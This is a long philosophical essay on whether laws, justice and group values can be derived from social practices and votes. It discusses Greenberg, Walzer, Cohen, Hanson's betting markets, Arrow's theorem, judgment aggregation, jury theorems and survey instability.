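Suppose a legislature bans vehicles from a park, to use Hart's example, and someone asks whether the ban covers bicycles. One way of reading statutes follows the ordinary meaning of "vehicle". Another follows the legislature's purpose, which may have been to keep the park quiet. A third, silly way follows ordinary meaning until 2040 and ignores the statute after that. Everything officials have done so far may be consistent with the silly reading, so something other than what they have done must make it wrong.

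A positivist will say that officials accept one of the sensible readings, but their acceptance is another fact about practice that can be interpreted in different ways. Greenberg thinks that only considerations of value can end this regress. For example, people should be able to foresee what the law will require of them, which is a reason to prefer ordinary meaning and a very good reason to reject the silly reading. He makes the same argument against Hart's theory in *Hartian positivism and normative facts*.

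Several philosophers have tried to answer Greenberg without giving up positivism. David Plunkett argues in *A Positivist Route for Explaining How Facts Make Law* (2012) that a positivist theory can meet Greenberg's demand for reasons. Berman (2024), in *How Practices Make Principles and How Principles Make Rules*, proposes a two-stage theory in which practices give rise to legal principles, and these principles determine the rules. On a theory like this, respect for a statute's words and respect for its purpose could both be principles of American law because judges regularly rely on both. The silly reading would fail because nobody relies on it. Burger and Powell would have disagreed about how much weight to give each principle.

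Greenberg could still ask why relying on a principle should make it part of the law. A positivist may answer that this is simply what law is, just as we need no moral reason why checkmate ends a game of chess. That is a fair answer when everyone can see how to continue the practice. It is less convincing in a dispute over a statute, such as the snail darter case, because judges, unlike chess players, appeal to the public good when they argue about what the rules are.

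Even if Greenberg is right, his argument does not show that there are stance-independent moral facts. The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma objected that the argument would rule out theories on which moral facts depend on people's attitudes. Greenberg replies in *How Facts Make Law and the nature of moral facts* that it does not. Another critic, Ram Neta, thinks social facts can determine moral facts as well as legal ones, a view Greenberg rejects in *On Practices and the Law*. If Neta is right, the values Greenberg adds to the votes and judgments could also be social facts.

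### Justice by shared meaning

The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought that justice depends on a society's understandings much as law depends on its practices. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that a society should distribute each good according to what that good means to its members. Bread, for example, can be the staff of life, the body of Christ, the symbol of the Sabbath or a means of hospitality, and for Walzer, who should get it depends on which of these it is. Likewise, if a society understands medical care as something for the sick, care should go to the sick and not to those who can pay most.

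Walzer thinks injustice often arises when people use their success in one area of life to dominate another. George Pullman, who made railway cars, built a town around his factory and tried to control his employees' lives as he controlled his machines. His wealth entitled him to the factory, but governing the town belonged to a different area of life.

This theory faces the usual difficulty about slavery and caste. Walzer accepts that in a village where everyone, including the lowest caste, really shares the beliefs behind the caste system, very unequal shares of grain may be just. But he adds that such agreement may be less complete than it looks. If the people at the bottom are secretly indignant, the principles behind their anger are also part of the village's understanding of justice.

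Dworkin reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983 and called its central ideal incoherent. His main objection was that people argue about justice, and need a theory of it, where they don't share an understanding. Americans pay for some medical care through taxes and let people buy more if they can afford it. Some think medical care should follow need, and others think people should be free to buy it like anything else. An observer could describe the American practice as an incomplete commitment to need or as a market with some charity added. If a shared meaning must be one that people actually agree on, Americans have none to apply to medical care.

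Walzer replied that July, also in The New York Review of Books. He accused Dworkin of avoiding the difficulties of politics and insisted that nobody can distribute goods to people without first understanding how those people make and value them. He had already written in his book that when people dispute what a good means, a just society is faithful to the dispute and gives them institutions in which to carry it on.

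Walzer is right that meanings matter, as the bread example shows, but knowing that a loaf is for the Sabbath only helps someone who already has a view about respecting other people's religion. His answer about disagreement has the same limitation. A society that is faithful to a dispute over medical care still has to decide who may speak, how to vote and what to do for the sick in the meantime. The standard for judging whether those arrangements are fair cannot come from the meaning that people are disputing.

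### Starting from what an institution is for

Some later philosophers agree that justice depends on existing practices but do not look for a shared meaning. In a 2008 paper, Andrea Sangiovanni called such theories "practice-dependent". He distinguished Walzer's approach, which is based on a society's culture, from one based on how an institution works and what it is for. People can disagree about the meaning of many goods and still belong to the same state or trade under the same treaties.

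Sangiovanni uses this approach to explain why people might owe more equality to fellow residents of a state than to foreigners. Residents pay taxes and obey the law, and so provide one another with the security and property system that anyone needs to earn a living. A person who does well has relied on all the others and owes them a fair return. Foreigners have not usually contributed in the same way, though he thinks residents owe them duties of justice too.

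Aaron James applies a similar method to international trade in *Fairness in Practice* (2012). He interprets trade as a practice in which countries rely on one another's markets in order to raise their national incomes. He then asks which principles for this practice nobody could reasonably reject, much as Scanlon does for individuals. He concludes that countries should share the gains from trade equally, except where unequal shares benefit poor countries. The principle covers only the gains, so a country may keep whatever wealth it would have had without trade.

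These theories explain why the same two people can owe each other different things as fellow citizens, trading partners or strangers. They are weakest when a practice has a bad purpose. The Atlantic slave trade also had participants, rules and a recognisable aim, and dividing its profits fairly among the traders would not have made it just. A defender of practice-dependence can reply that a practice must be morally acceptable before anyone asks how to share its benefits, and that the people it harms count as well as those who run it. This reply is right, but its test of acceptability comes from outside the practice, as the standard of fairness did for Walzer.

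### Cohen's argument that facts are never enough

In "Facts and Principles" (2003), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a fact can support a principle only with the help of another principle, and that the most basic principles do not rest on any facts. On his view, the fact that everyone in a country drives on the left supports a duty to drive on the left only when combined with another principle.

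1. *People in Britain should drive on the left.* This is because everyone else there drives on the left.
2. *People should follow the driving convention of the place they are in.* This is because drivers who break it cause crashes and injure people.
3. *People should not expose others to injury without good reason.* This is because injuries make people suffer.
4. *People should not make others suffer without good reason.*

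In each of the first three steps, the fact supports the principle only because of the principle in the next step. If everyone in Britain switched to driving on the right, the first principle would no longer hold, but the second still would. If crashes became harmless, the second would no longer hold either, but there would still be reason not to injure people in other ways. If nobody could suffer, the last principle would apply to no one. It would still be true that *if* someone could suffer, others should not make her suffer without good reason, so the principle does not depend on the fact that people do suffer.

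Cohen's general argument has three premises. First, whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does. Second, that explanation includes a more basic principle, which would hold whether or not the fact did. Third, nobody has an endless series of principles, each resting on the next. The explanations must therefore end with a principle that no fact supports.

This challenges every theory of justice discussed above. Walzer says that people should distribute goods according to the goods' shared meanings, but that principle cannot itself rest only on the shared meaning of some good. He defends it by saying that human beings make and live in meaningful worlds, and that we do justice to them by respecting what they have made. This demand for respect applies to every society, including one that doesn't respect its neighbours. Sangiovanni's argument likewise needs the principle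 that people who benefit from others' contributions owe them a fair return, whatever institutions exist. Practice-dependent theorists can accept this and say that such a principle is too vague to use until we know the institutions. If so, we need facts about practices to work out what justice requires in a particular place, but justice also rests on principles that don't depend on those practices.

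Cohen did not think he had proved moral realism. He said his argument was compatible with any view of what principles ultimately are, including the view that they merely express a person's commitments. A conventionalist can also keep her position by accepting that the chain ends with a principle against causing needless suffering, and adding that this principle is in force because people accept it. This would make their acceptance the principle's anchor. Cohen's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns grounds, the facts that support one principle given another.

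Constructivists seem to disagree with Cohen more directly. The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance rely on general facts when they choose principles. For example, they allow unequal pay partly because higher pay leads talented people to produce more, which may benefit the worst-off. Cohen objects that they are choosing sensible rules for running a society, and that any fairness in those rules comes from some more basic principle about how people should treat one another.

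A constructivist can answer that the choice rests on an idea of people as free and equal, not on a principle. But this idea faces the same dilemma as the ideal conditions. If it only describes people, it cannot guide the choice by itself. If it means that people *should* treat one another as free and equal, it is a principle that the procedure did not produce. Cohen's argument is stronger here, though it need not be a problem for someone who, like the later Rawls, openly starts from what citizens of a democracy already believe.

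Cohen's second premise is easier to doubt. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to accept its conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows. The tortoise then demands a further premise to support that one, and so on without end. Most philosophers conclude that some steps in reasoning don't need an extra premise. Perhaps "he is in pain" can likewise be a reason to help someone without any principle to support it. Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that morality does not depend on general principles, adds that the same fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. This is a serious reply to Cohen, but Rawls, Walzer, Sangiovanni and James cannot easily use it, because they all defend general principles.

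### Voting on values and betting on facts

If every practical principle combines a fact with a more basic value, as in Cohen's analysis, a government might let citizens decide the values and leave the facts to people who know about them. The economist Robin Hanson developed the best-known proposal of this kind in "Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?" (2013). He would use betting markets to decide the factual questions, because people who bet on wishful thinking lose money and people who know better can profit by betting against them.

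In Hanson's system, voters elect representatives, who define a numerical measure of national welfare and can later revise it. Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 100, officials will publish the score in ten years, and someone proposes a lower speed limit. Traders can buy two assets, each paying a dollar per point of the score. Trades in the first asset count only if the lower limit becomes law, and trades in the second count only if it does not. The exchange cancels and refunds the rest. If the first asset trades at $62 and the second at $60, traders expect the score to be two points higher with the lower limit, and the proposal becomes law.

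The prices may be misleading. If governments tended to lower speed limits only in prosperous times, traders would pay more for the first asset because they expected prosperity, even if the lower limit had no effect. Careful timing of the trades might reduce this problem. A more basic objection is that facts and values are often entangled, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 2002. Many of the goals people vote for, such as less poverty or safer roads, involve both, and so does measuring them.

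Suppose a household earns £12,000 a year, and the median household earns £24,000. One government counts a household as poor if it earns less than £15,000. Another uses 60% of the median, which is £14,400. The household is poor by both standards. Then every income rises by half, with no change in prices. The household now earns £18,000, which is above the first government's line but still below the second's, now £21,600. An economist can report both results, but to say whether the household has escaped poverty, she has to decide whether poverty means lacking necessities or falling too far behind other people, and that depends on why poverty is bad.

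"Safety" raises the same problem. In *One False Move* (1990), Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg pointed out that fewer children were dying on English roads than in 1971, although traffic had grown. But the share of seven- and eight-year-olds who went to school without an adult had fallen from 80% in 1971 to 9% in 1990. Much of the improvement may have come from parents keeping their children away from traffic. Whether the roads had become safer depends on whether a road counts as safe when children avoid it.

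Hanson can reply that representatives may make the measure as detailed as they like. They could use both poverty lines and give each a weight, or count the journeys children make alone as well as child deaths. This works well once people know what they want to measure, and it would force politicians to be clearer about their goals than they usually are. But people often learn what they left out of a goal only by pursuing it, so they can't finish choosing their values before anyone looks at the facts. Voters in 1971 who chose fewer child deaths as their goal would have got it, and might have noticed only later that their children no longer walked to school.

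## Whether a group has a single set of values to find

Hanson's plan to vote on values assumes that a government can learn what its citizens value from a vote. But while different heights can always be averaged, in some cases no fair procedure can combine people's differing views into one. Many people do not know exactly what they want, but the problem can arise even in a group where everyone does.

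### Parks, libraries and roads

Suppose someone leaves the town money that it can spend on parks, libraries or roads. Ninety-nine of the inhabitants vote, and they fall into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 voters | Parks | Libraries | Roads |
| 33 voters | Libraries | Roads | Parks |
| 33 voters | Roads | Parks | Libraries |

Parks beat libraries by 66 votes to 33, because the first and third groups prefer parks. Libraries beat roads by the same margin. But roads also beat parks by 66 to 33, although one would expect the opposite from the first two results. Whichever option the town picks, two-thirds of the voters prefer the same alternative.

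The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in 1785. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

Cycles can occur even when the groups are unequal. If the groups had 40, 35 and 25 members, parks would beat libraries by 65 to 35, libraries would beat roads by 75 to 25, and roads would beat parks by 60 to 40. Calling the result a three-way tie seems reasonable only when the groups are exactly equal.

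A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the council puts parks against libraries and then the winner against roads, roads win. In the town's cycle, whichever option is left out of the first vote wins the second, so the chair can get any result by choosing the first pair. Voters can also manipulate the result. The first group likes roads least, and it could prevent them from winning by voting for libraries over parks in the first round, against its real preference.

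### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the town just needs a better rule than majority voting. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether there could be one. He considered rules that start from each voter's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form, which in plain words are:

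1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works whatever rankings the voters have.
2. *Social ordering.* The result ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never in a cycle.
3. *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. *No dictator.* There is no voter whose preferences the group's ranking must follow whatever everyone else prefers.
5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of parks against libraries depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on where anyone puts roads.

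Arrow proved that when a group of two or more people has at least three options, no rule for combining their rankings meets all five conditions. The town's cycle shows that majority voting on each pair fails the second condition, which requires a consistent group ranking. A rule that always copied the mayor's ranking would fail only the fourth, which forbids letting one person's ranking always decide the group's.

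The Borda count fails the fifth. With four options, it gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second, and so on. In the encyclopedia's example, one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom of his list, A wins by 10 points to 9, even though no voter has changed which of the two he prefers.

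Arrow's theorem rules out a method that starts from rankings alone and meets the other four conditions for *every* combination of rankings that voters might have. A group can still have consistent preferences. If most of the ninety-nine voters had the same ranking, for example, majority voting would produce that ranking.

Some critics reject the conditions themselves. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow expected groups to be rational in the way individuals are. Arrow later answered that a group needs a consistent ranking so that its choice doesn't depend on the order in which it considers the options. That is a good answer, given what the chair could do with the town's cycle. The economist Amartya Sen showed that a slightly weaker version of the second condition is compatible with the other four. But Allan Gibbard proved that any such rule gives each member of some fixed set of people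 a veto, which is not much more attractive.

The fifth condition is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the American presidential election of 2000 to illustrate an objection by the political scientist Gerry Mackie. Whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush should not depend on voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running, but it is much less obvious that it should not depend on their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was running. A voter who ranked Nader between Gore and Bush may have cared more about the difference between those two than a voter who ranked Nader last.

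But a rule that uses such information gives people a reason to lie. The voter who moved B to the bottom of his list may have done so just to help A. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he meant his scheme for honest people. The fifth condition therefore makes more sense for elections than for a survey whose respondents gain nothing by misreporting what they want.

### Ways round the theorem

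One way round the theorem is to find questions on which people's preferences follow a pattern. Suppose the town is choosing an hour for shops to close on Sunday. Some people want noon, some four o'clock and some eight, and everyone likes an hour less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same order, such as earliest to latest, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. The top choice is the favourite of the median voter, whose favourite is in the middle when everyone's are lined up in that order.

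The town would then have a clear majority view even though its inhabitants still disagreed about when shops should close, as long as they saw the question as one of earlier or later. Parks, libraries and roads have no such natural order. Discussion might supply one, for instance if everyone came to see the choice as mainly about cost. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found that discussion sometimes does bring preferences closer to a common pattern.

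The other way is to collect more than rankings. Suppose the three groups of thirty-three voters also grade the options:

| | Parks | Libraries | Roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| Second group | Poor | Excellent | Fair |
| Third group | Fair | Poor | Excellent |
| Median grade | Fair | Good | Fair |

These grades fit the rankings that produced the cycle, but libraries now come first. Choosing by the median grade meets all five of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. But the method requires people to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If one voter's "good" is another's "fair", the grades may contain no more information than the rankings did, and a similar impossibility returns.

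A rule could also use the strength of people's preferences. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough unless we also compare one person's feelings with another's. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. But people make them all the time, for example when they give up a seat to someone on crutches, and rough comparisons may be enough for many public decisions.

These methods may help a town that can't agree, but they add something that wasn't in the town's rankings. The rankings alone do not show which option the town as a whole values most.

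### A court that contradicts itself

A group can also get into trouble over yes-or-no questions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a problem that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable if, and only if, he had a valid contract and broke it. Three judges vote:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
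| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote separately on the contract and the breach and then infer liability from the results.

In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each doubts a different one of these points. Each reason for buying the device therefore has majority support, but all three employees vote against buying it.

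List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule will not solve the problem in general. Their proof covers any method that allows every combination of judgments, as long as each person's judgments are consistent and complete, and that treats all people alike and all propositions alike. Treating propositions alike means that if exactly the same people support two propositions, the group accepts both or neither. No such method can guarantee that the group will answer every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its answers.

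Groups can avoid contradictions by giving something up. They can let a chairman settle contradictions, which means not treating all members alike, or they can require more than a simple majority. With three connected questions, a threshold of more than two-thirds prevents contradictions, but every majority in the court is exactly two-thirds, so the judges would decide nothing.

They can also vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. This suits courts, where the law separates the premises from the conclusion. It is harder with values, because people also reason from the conclusion back to the premises. One person opposes a ban on Sunday trade because she thinks shop workers don't need protection. Another is sure the ban would be intolerable and concludes that the workers can't need much protection. They will not agree on which question the town should vote on first.

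This is a problem for anyone who infers a public's values from separate polls. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority might well say no. An observer who listed the three results would attribute to the party a set of views that perhaps none of its members holds, just as none of the judges holds the court's set of views.

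### When a group takes a view of its own

A court does have to rule, and its ruling is the court's view even if some of the judges disagree with it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has built a general theory on cases like this. She rejects "summative" accounts of group belief, on which a group believes something when all or most of its members do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a group is truly social only if its members have a joint commitment. She thinks a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body.

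Margaret Gilbert's *On Social Facts* (1989) describes a college's food committee and library committee, which happen to have the same members. Every member may privately think that the college serves too much starch. If they have adopted this as the food committee's position, the food committee believes it, but the library committee has no view on starch. A summative account can't easily explain the difference, because the same people hold the same private beliefs on both committees.

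Conversely, members may settle on a position that few of them privately hold, perhaps because it was the only one nobody would oppose. The others then have reason to complain if a member later contradicts it without warning, which is why people in this situation say things like "speaking only for myself".

Some philosophers reply that Gilbert is describing what a group *accepts* for practical purposes, not what it believes. A committee can adopt a position because it needs one by Friday, but a person can't usually believe something for that reason. They may be right about the word "belief", but this does not affect her main point that a group can have a position that isn't a summary of its members' opinions.

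On Gilbert's account, a group's view is a social fact that its members create through joint commitment. A researcher who wants to know what a food committee thinks would do better to read its minutes than to survey its members. The account is much less help with large populations. A town has no joint commitment about Sunday opening until a council or a public meeting makes one in its name, and humanity as a whole has hardly any joint commitments. Researchers therefore have no comparable record to consult for most of what people call "our values".

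### Riker and Mackie on the will of the people

The American political scientist William Riker drew the most sweeping conclusion from these problems, arguing in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that there is no popular will apart from the rule used to measure it. Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) is the longest reply. According to Mackie, Riker rejected every theory on which public policy should reflect what citizens want. Riker thought democracy could promise only that voters sometimes remove their rulers.

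Riker relied partly on cycles and partly on the fact that different rules can give different results from the same votes. One of Mackie's own illustrations of this, with the town's options in place of his letters, has 100 voters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 voters | Parks | Libraries | Roads |
| 35 voters | Roads | Libraries | Parks |
| 25 voters | Libraries | Roads | Parks |

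Each of the three options wins under some familiar voting rule. If everyone votes once for a favourite, parks win with 40 votes. If the top two go to a run-off, roads beat parks by 60 to 40. Libraries would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote, and they also win the Borda count.

This doesn't yet show that the town has no preference. The first rule counts only favourites, so it can pick an option that 60 people like least. A bad thermometer gives a different reading from a good one, but there is still a temperature. Here, there is a strong argument that the town wants libraries.

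A harder case arises when good rules pick different winners. Suppose the same three groups had 51, 35 and 14 members. Parks would now beat each of the others by 51 votes to 49, although the 49 all rank parks last. Libraries would win by 114 points to 102 under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Condorcet would have said that the majority's preference for parks settles the matter, while Borda would have pointed out that libraries are at least everyone's second choice. No further study of the ballots could show which of them is right, because they disagree about how much a bare majority should count for. Developers who combine many people's ratings to train a language model have to make the same kind of choice.

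Mackie's reply to the argument from cycles is mainly empirical. He set out to examine every serious published claim of a cycle in real politics, including Riker's claim of one in the debates of the convention that drafted the American constitution. He also examined Riker's claim that manipulation of the political agenda brought about the American Civil War. He concludes that cycles and the manipulation that goes with them are too rare, do too little harm and are too easy to remedy to matter to the case for democracy.

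Simple arithmetic supports him. If three voters ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce a cycle, or about 6%. For a very large electorate the figure is about 9%, though it rises with more options. Real preferences are not random, and cycles should be rarer where most people think in terms of left and right.

His evidence is limited because legislatures seldom vote on every pair of options, so a cycle can go unnoticed, and historians have to reconstruct how people would have voted. This weakens both the claim that cycles are rare and Riker's claims to have found them. Even without cycles, the result could still depend on the voting method, which is the other half of Riker's case. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014) treats the two as separate questions, and parks beat libraries by 51 to 49 in an example that contains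 no cycle. However, Mackie says that Condorcet's and Borda's methods pick the same winner in most practical circumstances.

The evidence favours Mackie's view that democracy is not meaningless, but Riker was right that "what the people want" can be an incomplete question. It may mean what a majority prefers in head-to-head contests, what has the broadest support, or what the most people rank first. Each of these questions usually has an answer that anyone could work out from the ballots, and the answers often agree. When they differ, anyone who appeals to what the people want has to say which question they are asking and why it should decide the matter.

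Riker's conclusion would not help justify a dictatorship, though some people have thought it would. Mackie recalls an acquaintance who told him that China needed Communist Party rule because Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be arbitrary. But if a people has no will that a vote can reveal, the Party cannot claim to be carrying out the people's will either.

### A vote as evidence

The voters so far have been saying what they want, but jurors vote on a question of fact. The defendant is guilty or not regardless of what the jurors think, and each vote is evidence about which is true. On this view of voting, a cycle would show that some voters had made a mistake, not that there was no right answer.

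Condorcet also gave the main argument for trusting such votes. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct one. Then, according to Condorcet's jury theorem, for odd numbers of voters, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). Together that makes about 0.65. The same method gives the figures for larger groups:

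| Chance that each voter is right | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

As the second row shows, if voters are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large majority is almost certainly wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, mention an argument that voters can't remain this unreliable, because people who found out that they were usually wrong could reverse their judgments. But they would have to find out first, and people who approve of slavery rarely get a correction comparable to that of a juror, who may eventually learn that a man she convicted was innocent.

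The theorem also needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that whether there is one may depend on the wording of the question. If British voters had been asked in 2016 whether they *preferred* to stay in the European Union, they would have been reporting a preference. Whether membership was *better for the country* sounds like a question they could get wrong. The actual ballot asked whether Britain *should* remain or leave, and whether that has a correct answer depends on one's view of moral and political facts. A realist thinks it may have one. A constructivist may agree, since there could be a right answer about what people would accept under ideal conditions.

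### When voters make the same mistake

Independence is the condition that real voters are least likely to meet. It means that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Secret ballots prevent people from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this isn't enough. Voters may have read the same reports, learned the same concepts at school or sat in the same hot courtroom, and a shared influence that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the rest.

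Suppose the evidence is helpful three times out of four, and each voter then has a 70% chance of being right. The rest of the time it is misleading, and each voter's chance falls to 30%. Overall, each voter is still right 60% of the time, as in the table. But a majority of 11 is now right about 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 75%. Adding a million more voters would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining errors come from cases where the evidence misleads most people.

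An influential person can have the same effect. Suppose each voter in a large group either follows an opinion leader or judges independently, and those who judge independently have a 60% chance of being right. A result that Dietrich and Spiekermann report implies that if each voter has more than a one-in-six chance of following the leader, the majority will usually be wrong whenever the leader is.

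Considering only cases with the same evidence may well make the voters' remaining errors independent, but it doesn't save the theorem when that evidence is misleading, because people are then more likely to be wrong than right. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, an innocent man looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. The more jurors watch the video, the more likely a majority is to convict him.

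Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore defend a more modest theorem. If voters face helpful evidence more often than equally misleading evidence, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy stops short of certainty. This is a reason to prefer a large electorate to a small one, other things being equal, but not to think that a huge majority must be right.

Agreement is especially doubtful evidence on moral questions, because people in one society share so many of the influences that form their moral opinions. Nearly all the free citizens of a slaveholding society may have heard the same sermons and profited from the same trade. Their agreement would then be only slightly better evidence than the opinion of a few of them. Agreement between societies that had little contact would be stronger evidence.

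Shared influences matter only when a vote is meant as evidence. The ballot would count the townspeople's private opinions on Sunday opening just as accurately if all seventy who don't mind it had copied their view from one newspaper article.

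## Whether people and societies can be wrong about what they value

A ballot can count the townspeople's private opinions on Sunday opening only if they already have opinions. Most people will give some answer when a stranger politely asks them a question, whether they have held the view for years or form it on the spot. Someone who forms her answer on the spot has not misreported what she values, because she had no view on the question before she was asked.

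### Answers that change from one interview to the next

In a 1964 essay, the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that a great many answers to political surveys are like this. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Based on votes in Congress, he estimated that eighteen congressmen in twenty would have stayed on the same side. People's loyalty to a party was far more stable than their views on the policies parties pursue.

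Converse found that these people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 as well as their answers in 1958 did. If they had been changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better guide, because there had been less time to change. He concluded that some people had a firm opinion on a given question, and that most of the rest answered more or less at random. This explanation fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power. He estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion about that.

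A simple version of his explanation reproduces the typical result. Suppose that six people in twenty have a firm view and the other fourteen toss a coin each time they are asked. The six will repeat their earlier answers, and about seven of the fourteen will do so by chance, for a total of about thirteen.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions were at fault. If a question is vague, someone with a steady view may agree with it one year and disagree two years later. Once he allowed for such errors, people's underlying views looked very stable. His account also explains why the answers from 1956 were as good a guide to people's answers in 1960 as those from 1958. If people's views stay the same and each interview adds a fresh error, it makes no difference how far apart the interviews are. So the pattern Converse relied on does not show whether he or Achen was right.

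If random errors are the problem, asking more questions should help. Suppose half of the variation in people's answers is random error. If the same people answer a question in two different years, their answers will have a correlation of only 0.5, even if nobody's view changes. (A correlation of 1 would mean the first answer predicted the second perfectly.) But if researchers average ten equally good questions on the same subject, many of the errors cancel, and the correlation between one year's average and the next rises to about 0.91.

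Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, found that the more American survey questions they averaged on a broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, the more stable people's positions became, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty. The averages also predicted votes for president much better than single answers did. Ansolabehere, in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, attributes errors in survey answers to vague concepts, confusing wording and respondents who aren't paying attention. These errors need not be enormous. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* estimates that random error accounts for 23% of the variation in answers to a set of questions about political issues.

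This is good evidence that most people have steady political leanings, but weaker evidence that they have views on particular policies. A woman who generally distrusts government may never have thought about who should build power stations. If she improvises answers to ten such questions, her distrust will influence all of them, so her average will be stable even though she had no opinion on any of them. Converse's critics seem to be right about broad outlooks, but he may still be right about many of the specific questions that governments have to decide.

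John Zaller and Stanley Feldman suggested in 1992 that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer survey questions from whichever ones come to mind. Someone in the town might like quiet Sundays and also hate running out of milk. If she objects to shops opening on Sundays when asked in March but doesn't mind it in June, she may not have been wrong about her values either time. She cares about both but has never had to decide how much quiet she would give up to be able to buy milk on a Sunday.

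### When choosing and pricing disagree

Some conflicts between people's answers are too regular to be random errors. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

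Participants in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments often chose a safer bet over a long shot. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people wanted more for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, whereas random errors would have produced many reversals in both directions.

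Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same thing among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake. They designed experiments to rule out a long list of possible explanations, and reported in 1979 that the reversals were still there. A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust it enough, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning.

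Suppose a participant chooses a safer bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. If she notices the conflict and says that the price was a slip, she was wrong about what the long shot was worth to her. If she feels that both answers were right, there may be no fact about which bet she values more, and she would be mistaken to think that she had a single ranking of the two.

A council could face the same difficulty. Residents asked to choose between a quiet Sunday and a new playground might choose the quiet Sunday, but offer to pay more for the playground. The council could know both answers and still not know which one to follow.

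### Buchanan's claim about choice

The economist James Buchanan, who had criticised Arrow's theorem in 1954, went further in a short 1982 note, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, where he objects to the idea that people carry around complete rankings of everything they might want. If they did, a mind that knew everyone's ranking and all the available resources could distribute goods exactly as a market would. Buchanan thinks people make real choices instead of looking up the answer in a ranking. An economist can describe those choices afterwards *as if* they had followed a ranking, but people produced that ranking by choosing.

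In the passage that Liberty Fund reproduces, he concludes that even an "omniscient designer" could not duplicate the results of voluntary exchange. Participants do not know what they will choose until they enter the exchange, so he thinks the designer cannot know either, unless people have no free will.

This conclusion doesn't follow from what the participants know. A woman may not know she will order soup until she reaches the counter of her usual café, but the waiter may have known since she came in. If her order depends on her habits, her hunger and the menu, someone who knew enough about these could predict it. Buchanan needs the stronger claim that nothing settles in advance what she will order. That is a claim about free will, and watching markets gives little reason to believe it.

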